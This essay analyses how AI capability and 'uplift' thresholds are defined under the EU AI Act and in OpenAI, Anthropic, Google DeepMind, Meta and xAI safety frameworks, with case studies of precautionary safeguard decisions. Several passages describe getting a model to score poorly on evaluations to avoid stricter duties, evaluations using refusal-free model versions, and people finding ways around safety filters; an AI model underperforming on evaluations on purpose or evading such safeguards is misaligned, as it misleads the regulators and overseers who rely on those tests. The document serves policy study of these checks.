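Whatever "most advanced" means, a compute threshold that nobody updates has the same effect as the de re reading. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the figure as a product of 2023 and reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),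 left the figure unchanged, and the official amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still has 10^25. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have adopted a delegated act, the instrument it would use to change the figure.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. In early December, it was still unclear whether the Commission had published the list or designated any model.

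### What a provider has to show

A provider can argue in its notification against the classification of its model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* describes this as arguing that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, while the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes it as demonstrating that the model does not present a systemic risk.

Article 52(2) is closer to the blog's version. It lets a provider show that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". "That requirement" is the one about high-impact capabilities, so on a literal reading the provider admits that the model has the capabilities but denies that it presents systemic risks.

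The Commission accepts both arguments, and the definitions explain why. The provider always has to show that its model does not present systemic risks. Because systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, showing that the model lacks those capabilities is sufficient. Freshfields describes this argument, but it is not necessary. The Commission's FAQ confirms that a provider can also admit that its model has high-impact capabilities and show that, for some other reason, it presents no systemic risks.

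A provider that denies H relies on the de dicto reading. For example, a company that trained a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could show that the model's scores were far below those of the current leaders. The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the same scores would be less persuasive for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

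A provider that admits H faces a harder task, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to conclude that the model poses no systemic risks. According to the guidelines, a model whose provider relies on existing or planned mitigations "still poses systemic risks", which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. As in SB 53, the rules avoid circularity by counting mitigations only later, when the provider has to show that it is managing those risks.

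The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed for a model with high-impact capabilities. A company that removes virology from its training data would be a difficult case. The removal is a mitigation, but it also changes what the model can do, and the guidelines include data curation among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities. The company could say that its model lacks an ability, rather than that a filter blocks its use. But the model would probably still match the leading models at most other tasks, so the company would also have to show that the model presented no other systemic risk.

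The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. In practice, the guidelines bind only the Commission's own enforcement staff. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

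### A way to measure the comparison

Article 51 requires technical tools for evaluating high-impact capabilities, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned outside experts to propose such tools. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a chosen reference model's score.

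They illustrate the method with 33 models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used general test, with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH
- HumanEval, a programming test

They would add software and machine learning engineering tasks in a real version.

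The researchers first put the results on a common scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this first component as general capability. In their example, it accounts for 69 percent of the variation between the models. With each result entered as a fraction of 1, the formula is:

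Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The reference model in the example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, with results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Its combined score is about 0.98 with the rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, score at least that high. Mistral Large is slightly below, at 0.94, and would have matched GPT-4o with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

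Which models qualify depends more on the choice of reference model than on the statistics. The researchers call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and suggest OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic for July 2025. If the regulator had used o1-preview as the reference, which scored 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. The method would work with either reference model, and the researchers leave the choice to the regulator.

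They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, partly because benchmarks stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. They want the threshold to follow "the evolving collection of the 'most advanced models'", and they accept that some models will then stop counting as having high-impact capabilities. This method applies the de dicto reading at each update. It goes further than the Commission's guidelines, under which a model is assessed when its provider notifies the Commission. If the Commission adopted the method in full, it would have to decide whether to release providers from their duties for models that fall below the new threshold.

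Their example also shows that a model's test score can differ from its real ability. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, came third from bottom because it kept running out of space before giving an answer, while the related model DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. The researchers also propose exempting weak models from the full set of tests if they score below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50 percent, so it would have been exempted because of a fault in the test.

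They know a company might seek such a result on purpose. Their proposed remedies include a ban on training with the test questions and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets a substantially better score by the same methods. They also think a company would be embarrassed to publish poor results. That seems right for a leading developer, but less so for one that sells a cheap model and wants to avoid the extra duties.

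The question-and-answer tests use simple prompts and, for most benchmarks, average the results of three runs. This suits Article 3(64), because a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every model rather than the best possible elicitation. The same method would be a poor way to apply "capable of causing a critical harm", because an average can hide the one prompt that gets dangerous help.

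Preliminary checks suggest that the ranking is fairly stable. When the researchers removed each benchmark in turn and compared the new order with the old one, the result was never below 0.91, where 1 means no change. But a stable ranking doesn't prove that the score measures what matters. A model that is outstanding at biology and ordinary at everything else would get little credit for its biology skills. The researchers also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models with systemic risk, and their study does not represent the Commission's position.

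### Adding tests for harm

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, addresses that gap. Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour. A third study in the series covers reach.

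"Combines" could mean that a model must satisfy both tests or that either is enough. Requiring both would cover fewer models than accepting either. Vanschoren's practical scheme falls between the two. Every model would undergo inexpensive capability tests, along with tests for manipulation and loss of control. Most models that scored low and showed no warning signs would need no further testing. Models above the capability threshold, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would undergo more demanding tests for specific dangers.

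This would bring the comparison closer to the danger the law is about, but it may not fit Article 3(64), which concerns only how capable a model is. A model that was dangerous but not especially capable could come under the rules only by designation. Annex XIII allows this because it includes "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", though the Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

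A model can do well on some safety benchmarks by refusing requests. AI Luminate, one of Vanschoren's examples, measures how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal output, and many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the test shows how often the model tries to do something harmful, not whether it would succeed. If the Commission let a good result keep a model out of the systemic-risk class, it would be giving credit for refusal training, which its guidelines rule out. Testing versions without safeguards would avoid this. Vanschoren mentions that some evaluations of biological and chemical risk already include such versions, but he warns that most safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the risks.

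### From "reasonably foreseeable" to scenarios

Providers of models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" has practical effect at this stage. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Vanschoren, who worked from the third draft, lists four risks that providers must always assess: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

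The draft was more concrete than the Act. Article 3(65) refers to "negative effects" on public health, while the draft described a model that lowers the barriers to carrying out a biological attack. The draft also listed sources of risk that the Act's definition does not specify, including a model's tendencies, its access to tools, how the company releases it and the extent of human oversight. The evaluation methods ranged from written questions to experiments with human participants, so they covered both what a model can do alone and what a person can do with it.

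A provider still has to turn each risk into something it can test. It might write a scenario in which a biology graduate with no experience of handling viruses has six months and a way around the model's refusals. It could then set risk tiers. In the lowest, the model only repeats textbook material. In a middle tier, it can correct the graduate's mistakes, and in the highest, it can guide the whole project. The provider can decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires, then test which tier its model has reached.

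The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves open whether the person in the scenario is a graduate or a professor, and whether six months is the right length of time. Two providers could make different choices and put identical models in different tiers, as can happen with thresholds under SB 53. The final Code at least makes it easier to find out who made the choice. According to the Commission's 2026 study, the Code's eighth commitment requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and to describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks.

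The EU can also question a provider's choices more directly than California can. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, under conditions the provider did not choose. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

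## "Meaningful uplift" in developers' safety frameworks

Uplift is the difference between what a person could do with a model and what the same person could do without it. If a biology graduate has a 2 percent chance of growing a dangerous virus with a library and a search engine, and a 9 percent chance if she can also use a model, the uplift is 7 percentage points. The schema "U is able to do X using M" covers only the second figure, so it can be true even when the model adds nothing.

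A developer that bases a threshold on uplift has to specify four things:

- who gets the help
- which task the help is for
- which baseline applies
- how much better the person must do

SB 53's exclusion for public information supplies part of a baseline, but the Act leaves the rest to each developer.

### What the frameworks specify

The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses all four. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That would include a biology graduate but probably not someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The framework does not define "meaningful".

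A model can reach the higher "Critical" level either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing all the work of making a biological threat with no human involved. The second route does not involve uplift to a person.

OpenAI is also unusually clear about which circumstances count. Its tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, the best available supporting software and, if OpenAI plans to release the parameters, fine-tuning. This broad reading of "can" supports the engineer who called the retrained model "capable".

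The 2025 wording still appears to apply, although OpenAI is working on a replacement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on August 18. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 definition of "Critical", and by early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it rated a model Critical on September 1. Its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. These changes affect how OpenAI handles dangerous models more than how it identifies them.

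Anthropic has used several adverbs for much the same idea. Until 2026, its main weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 version, uses "meaningfully assist" instead. According to the version history published by Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. English has no fixed order for these adverbs, so the wording alone doesn't establish that "substantially" requires more than "significantly".

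Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2), much like OpenAI's distinction between known and novel threats. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The current version, 3.4 (2026), took effect on July 8. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to at least its ASL-3 protections (filters, access controls and security measures) when a model reaches either threshold, whatever its competitors do.

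The policy may not be the document that binds Anthropic in California. Stelling and colleagues note that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. They scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of early 2025 covered models that could "significantly assist" with high-impact cyberattacks, which meant cutting the attacker's costs or resources by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version refers instead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios. Stelling and colleagues reproduce a scenario that describes the task much more exactly than "cyberattacks" does. In it, a model breaks into a large company's network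 without human help, although the company has patched all its software and requires a second proof of identity at login.

| Threshold | Who | Task | Baseline | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to 2021 tools | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them |
| Anthropic, before version 3 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using weapons of mass destruction | The internet, in the company's own trials | "Significantly" |
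| Anthropic, added in March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Developing such weapons | Implied: what the programme can already do | "Substantially" |
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Any attacker | High-impact cyberattacks | Implied: the cost without the model | A factor of ten in cost or resources |
| Meta, highest level (2025) | Any attacker | A listed threat scenario | Implied: everything else available | "Uniquely enable" |

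### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer can compare its model with the tools available on a fixed date, as OpenAI does, or with those available when it runs the test. The two methods give similar results at first, but the results differ more over time. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task, a better model appears each year, and developers treat a gain of 10 percentage points as meaningful.

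| Year | Chance of success with the new model | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the best tool already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2024 | 8% | 7 points | 5 points |
| 2025 | 15% | 14 points | 7 points |
| 2026 | 24% | 23 points | 9 points |

Uplift measured against the fixed baseline accumulates, and the 2025 model crosses the threshold. No model crosses it when uplift is measured against the moving baseline, so each developer could truthfully report that its own model made no meaningful difference, even though the novice's chance has risen from 1 percent to 24 percent.

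Rival models make this worse. If two companies release equally good models in the same week and each counts the other's as part of the baseline, neither model provides any uplift. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording has this problem if other companies' models count, because two models that enable the same attack can't both do so uniquely. The result also depends on facts unrelated to the model being tested. If one company withdrew its model, the other's would begin to provide uplift without any change to its parameters.

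A moving baseline still suits some decisions about what to do with a dangerous model. Withholding it, for example, protects few people if anyone can download a rival's equally capable model. But this doesn't show that the withheld model is harmless, and the argument no longer holds if the rival later adds safeguards.

OpenAI's framework keeps its capability threshold reasonably separate from rivals' releases. The threshold uses tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so a rival's release can't keep a model below it. OpenAI considers rivals later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more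 protective than the other developer.

That last condition is easy to meet, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, but it has the same flaw as the moving baseline, because once one unprotected model is in circulation, a second may add little risk and a third even less. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic's commitment to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do would prevent this, at least for chemical and biological weapons.

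A fixed baseline also has problems. To recreate the tools people had in 2021, a tester has to block chatbots and search engines that write their own answers. Even then, the people in the trial may have learned some of their biology from a chatbot. As models improve, nearly every new one may cross the threshold, and the threshold would then no longer help a company decide which models need the most attention.

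Tools other than AI change too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easier access to laboratory equipment. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of success with 2021 tools, 4 percent with everything available today except AI, and 12 percent with a model as well. The total gain since 2021 is 11 percentage points, but the model accounts for only 8 of them. OpenAI's word "counterfactual" suggests counting only the 8 points, while its reference to 2021 suggests counting all 11. If the threshold were 10 points, the model would cross it only under the second reading.

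A third option is a baseline of today's tools without AI. SB 53's exclusion for public information works this way, since information from another foundation model doesn't count as available elsewhere. Anthropic similarly compared its models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. In its trials on planning a bioweapon, the control group had only basic internet resources. OpenAI's "unlimited access" sets a stronger baseline, because it could include costly databases and journals that few novices would have. That leaves less for the model to add, so this part of OpenAI's wording makes the threshold harder to cross.

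### Ratio or difference

Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, and another raises a state programme's chance from 40 percent to 60 percent. With p₀ as the chance without the model and p₁ as the chance with it, the two usual measures of uplift disagree about which model helps more:

| | p₀ | p₁ | Ratio (p₁ ÷ p₀) | Difference (p₁ − p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
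| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| State programme | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |

The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. The second model adds two successes on average if ten state programmes try, while the first adds nine if a thousand novices try. So a developer that knows only the difference for one person can misjudge which model is more dangerous.

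Ratios are hard to measure when the baseline is close to zero. If 0.1 percent of novices succeed without the model and 1 percent succeed with it, then in a trial with 100 novices in each group, the group without the model would have no successes about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100), leaving the ratio undefined. About a third of the time, neither group would have any successes, so the trial would show no difference even though the model makes success ten times as likely. Differences are hard to detect when the baseline is high. Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants, but the participants without the model did surprisingly well, so there was little room for improvement.

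Because full success is so rare, developers usually test parts of the task. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each stage without a model and 70 percent with one, and that the stages are independent. The ratio for a single stage is only 1.4. For the whole task it is

0.7^5 ÷ 0.5^5 ≈ 16.8% ÷ 3.1% ≈ 5.4.

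The difference, by contrast, falls from 20 points for one stage to about 14 for all five. A numerical threshold could therefore be too strict or too lax if the developer doesn't state whether it applies to one stage or to the whole task.

OpenAI's biological threshold doesn't specify a ratio or a difference. Its word "enables" suggests that the person can't do the task without the model but can with it. In the general template for modal phrases, p₀ is below the probability t that counts as being able, and p₁ is at or above it. If t is 50 percent, the second model enables the state programme, but the first doesn't enable the novice. If t is 0.5 percent, the first model enables the novice, but the second doesn't enable the state programme, which could already make the weapon. Meta's "uniquely enable" has the same structure and also leaves t open. Anthropic's "significantly help" and "substantially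 uplift" don't require anyone to go from unable to able, so a large improvement for a competent state programme can count.

The companies have been more willing to use ratios for quantities they can measure in time or money. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model makes a generational improvement possible in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Google's early 2025 cyber level used a factor of ten in cost or resources. Its later phrase, "additional expected harm", suggests a difference rather than a ratio, but to calculate it Google would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how bad each attack would be.

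### Which novices?

The phrase "could provide meaningful uplift to novices" does not specify how many novices must benefit. When an English plural has no "some" or "all" before it, the share of the group that must fit the claim varies. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although most ticks don't carry it, while "seat belts protect passengers" would be false if they protected only a few.

Suppose a thousand novices use a model and 900 of them gain nothing. Another 90 gain 2 percentage points each, and the remaining 10, who are patient and good at checking the model's answers, gain 50 points each. On the broadest reading, which requires only that the model help some novice, it easily provides meaningful uplift. It does not if it must help the typical novice, who gains nothing.

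On a third reading, the threshold concerns novices as a class. If all thousand attempted the task, the model would add

90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.50 = 6.8

expected successes. Whether that is meaningful depends on what a success would cost the rest of the world, and for a pandemic virus even one is far too many. But very few novices ever want to make a weapon, so a developer that adopts this reading also has to estimate how many will try and whether they are likely to be among the ten.

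OpenAI's text supports two of these readings. It associates the High threshold with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks, and frequency is a property of a class. But its testing rules target the high end of what attackers are likely to get from the model, which suggests a concern with the most effective novices. The phrase "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" defines who is a novice but doesn't require the model to help every one of them, so it doesn't settle which reading is right. Nothing in the framework supports a reading based on the typical novice.

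An average over novices can hide the dangerous cases, just as an average over prompts can. In the example, the average gain is 0.68 points, which sounds negligible. A trial that gave the model to forty novices would also have about a 67 percent chance (0.99^40) of including none of the ten who benefit most. A developer concerned about those people would do better to recruit novices who have already shown skill and persistence, and to report the highest gains along with the average.

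OpenAI's framework and the post that introduced it also differ in their use of "could". The framework defines High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase" existing pathways to severe harm, while the post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says they "could amplify" such pathways. A model might meet the post's wording if it would help novices only after someone had built better software around it. The framework's wording is stricter, but OpenAI treats any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it would probably want to take such software into account.

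### Words or numbers

The developers' best argument for words like "meaningful" is that nobody yet knows which numbers to choose. OpenAI bases its thresholds on threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might cause a disaster, and those accounts change as researchers learn more. Anthropic gave a similar reason for revising its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. A number that suited the old account may measure the wrong thing under the new one.

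Anthropic's first policy set a numerical safety buffer that proved hard to verify. Tests had to show that a model would stay below a threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. In a review after a year, the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such results with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead let a model keep the lower level of safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording is easier to comply with, partly because it is hard to show that anyone has breached it.

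A numerical threshold can also be ambiguous if it is unclear what the number measures. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. The two can differ greatly, because if a shortage of computing power holds research back, researchers who work twice as fast won't produce new capabilities twice as fast. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities.

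Precise thresholds also encourage developers to aim just below them. A company that had published a threshold of "a gain of 10 points in our planning trial" could choose an easier task, on which the control group does well, or stop testing once it had a result of 9. OpenAI leaves room for judgement partly for this kind of reason. It bases its determination on automated test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. A committee with that discretion can decide that a low score came from a bad test, but it can also discount an inconvenient high score.

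Stelling and colleagues are among the critics. In a 2025 assessment, they scored companies on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies define the risk they will accept and turn it into thresholds. OpenAI scored highest with 28 percent, followed by Meta with 27, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 21. The median was 17 percent. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would still have scored only 39 percent, the lowest such maximum among the study's four categories.

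Stelling and colleagues would have accepted a qualitative answer for the basic criterion on risk tolerance, such as a scenario that the company promises not to allow, so demands for numbers don't fully explain these scores. They wanted measurable conditions where possible, each paired with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches that level. They argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. An explicit tolerance also makes any later weakening visible.

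xAI, the company behind the Grok models, provides the study's most striking example. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The study doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, and the company may have decided that they were poorly chosen. But outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific. If it had referred to "meaningful" cyber capabilities, xAI could have kept the wording and released the same model.

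The assessment has limits as evidence about thresholds. It measured whether a commitment was present, so a company could have scored well with a precise threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. Its scores involve judgement, although several researchers reviewed them and published their reasons. SaferAI, which employed the researchers, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which introduced Risk Reports that are supposed to quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold for novel weapons. Such reports let a company publish risk figures without putting a number in the threshold itself, but readers see the figures only after the company has chosen the threshold's wording.

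Developers could keep "meaningful" in the threshold and still publish the test results they would treat as crossing it. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. But the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports on individual models. If OpenAI published the thresholds before testing each model, outsiders could see when it changed one or overrode a result. But its engineers would also know exactly which score to stay under, so the company would need to withhold some test questions from them.

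## "Cannot rule out": acting on what tests leave open

When a developer says it cannot rule out that its model could help a novice make a weapon, it is describing its evidence rather than claiming that the model has this ability. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have put expensive safeguards on several models because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, though they did not claim to have found one.

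Poor testing makes it easier to say "we cannot rule it out", but it doesn't make the model any more dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model can help a novice make a weapon, and will treat the danger as ruled out if that chance falls below 5 percent. Let s be the share of dangerous models that its test would catch, and assume that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance is

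0.2 × (1 − s) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8).

If a model passes a careful test that catches 95 percent of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. If it passes a careless test that catches only 30 percent, the chance is still about 15 percent. So of two developers with identical models, only the one who tests carefully can rule out the danger.

The careless developer can also truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. Careless testing therefore lets it avoid safeguards under a rule that requires them only once it has such evidence, but not under a rule that requires them until it has ruled the danger out.

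### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, after releasing every earlier model under the weaker ASL-2 standard. In its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". It had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks" was not possible, though it had been for every previous model. Anthropic did rule out a need for the stricter ASL-4 standard for Opus 4, and a need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time.

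Under the policy then in force, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. Read literally, the policy required these protections for Opus 4. Anthropic nevertheless described its decision to apply them as proactive, and pointed out that the policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. It added that it might remove the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Even then, the policy would have required them unless Anthropic had also determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

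A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that a company treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but when the label is provisional, the company commits to further study and can change its mind without admitting a mistake.

ASL-3 required filters that check requests and answers in real time and block help with long, multi-step weapons work. Anthropic also set up rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes theft harder because the parameters make up a very large file. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing when its newest model was Claude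 Sonnet 3.7, which did not need ASL-3 protections.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similarly designed 2023 experiment with older models had found no statistically significant difference.

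This is good evidence that Opus 4 helps people write better plans. But the threshold was about making and using weapons, and a person with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory, which is why Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies. With groups this small, a few unusually diligent people could also have shifted the averages.

### ChatGPT agent and a series of small steps

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

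The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than its predecessors. All of these models beat the average human score of 40 percent, including GPT-4o, a much older model that OpenAI had not treated as High. On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, the agent had the best score of any model tested but scored below the median expert's 42 percent. It did better when the answer was in obscure publications. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten such questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

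OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. The experts saw substantial potential uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers moving between fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even a partly experienced person back by months. So the strongest evidence was about people more skilled than the novices in the High threshold. OpenAI had identified help for experts as a separate concern, and said it had put safeguards against it in place before launch.

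OpenAI justified the label mainly by the trend across its models. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and although each improvement looked minor, it believed that several together could bring a model to the High threshold. Considering improvements together avoids the problem with a moving baseline, against which no single model may ever seem to make a meaningful difference.

The label led OpenAI to train the agent to refuse weapons requests, run all of its traffic through a two-stage filter, and ban users who tried to get dangerous help. OpenAI was much more confident about these safeguards than about the capability, claiming that with them in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". That claim also needs evidence, and outsiders have trouble checking it. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* similarly argues that outsiders have practically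 no way to falsify a claim to have implemented High security controls.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak said the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the decision as a best practice.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that can only clear a model

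The programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was OpenAI's first to get the High label for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again disclaims definitive evidence, but explains that the company "cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". (The extra "possibility" and "may" add caution but little meaning, since a company that can't rule out that something may be so can't rule out that it is so.)

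OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each attack needed skill at finding advanced weaknesses, the ability to run an attack from start to finish, and consistency. It chose a test for each of these three requirements and set a passing threshold. Earlier models had failed at least one test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It improved most clearly on simulated networks, where it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

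A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time would pass about 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^16), so the score is a better measure of whether a model can succeed at least once than of whether it succeeds reliably. OpenAI measured consistency with a different test, which involved finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and its predecessor scored 87 percent.

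OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. If that is right, a model that falls short on any of them is not High, but even the best scores can't establish that a model is High. They can only leave the company unable to rule it out, which was the result for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A failed test shows that a model lacks a capability only if the testers brought out its full ability, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. A high score may not carry over to a real network whose defenders are watching, because the practice networks had no such defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

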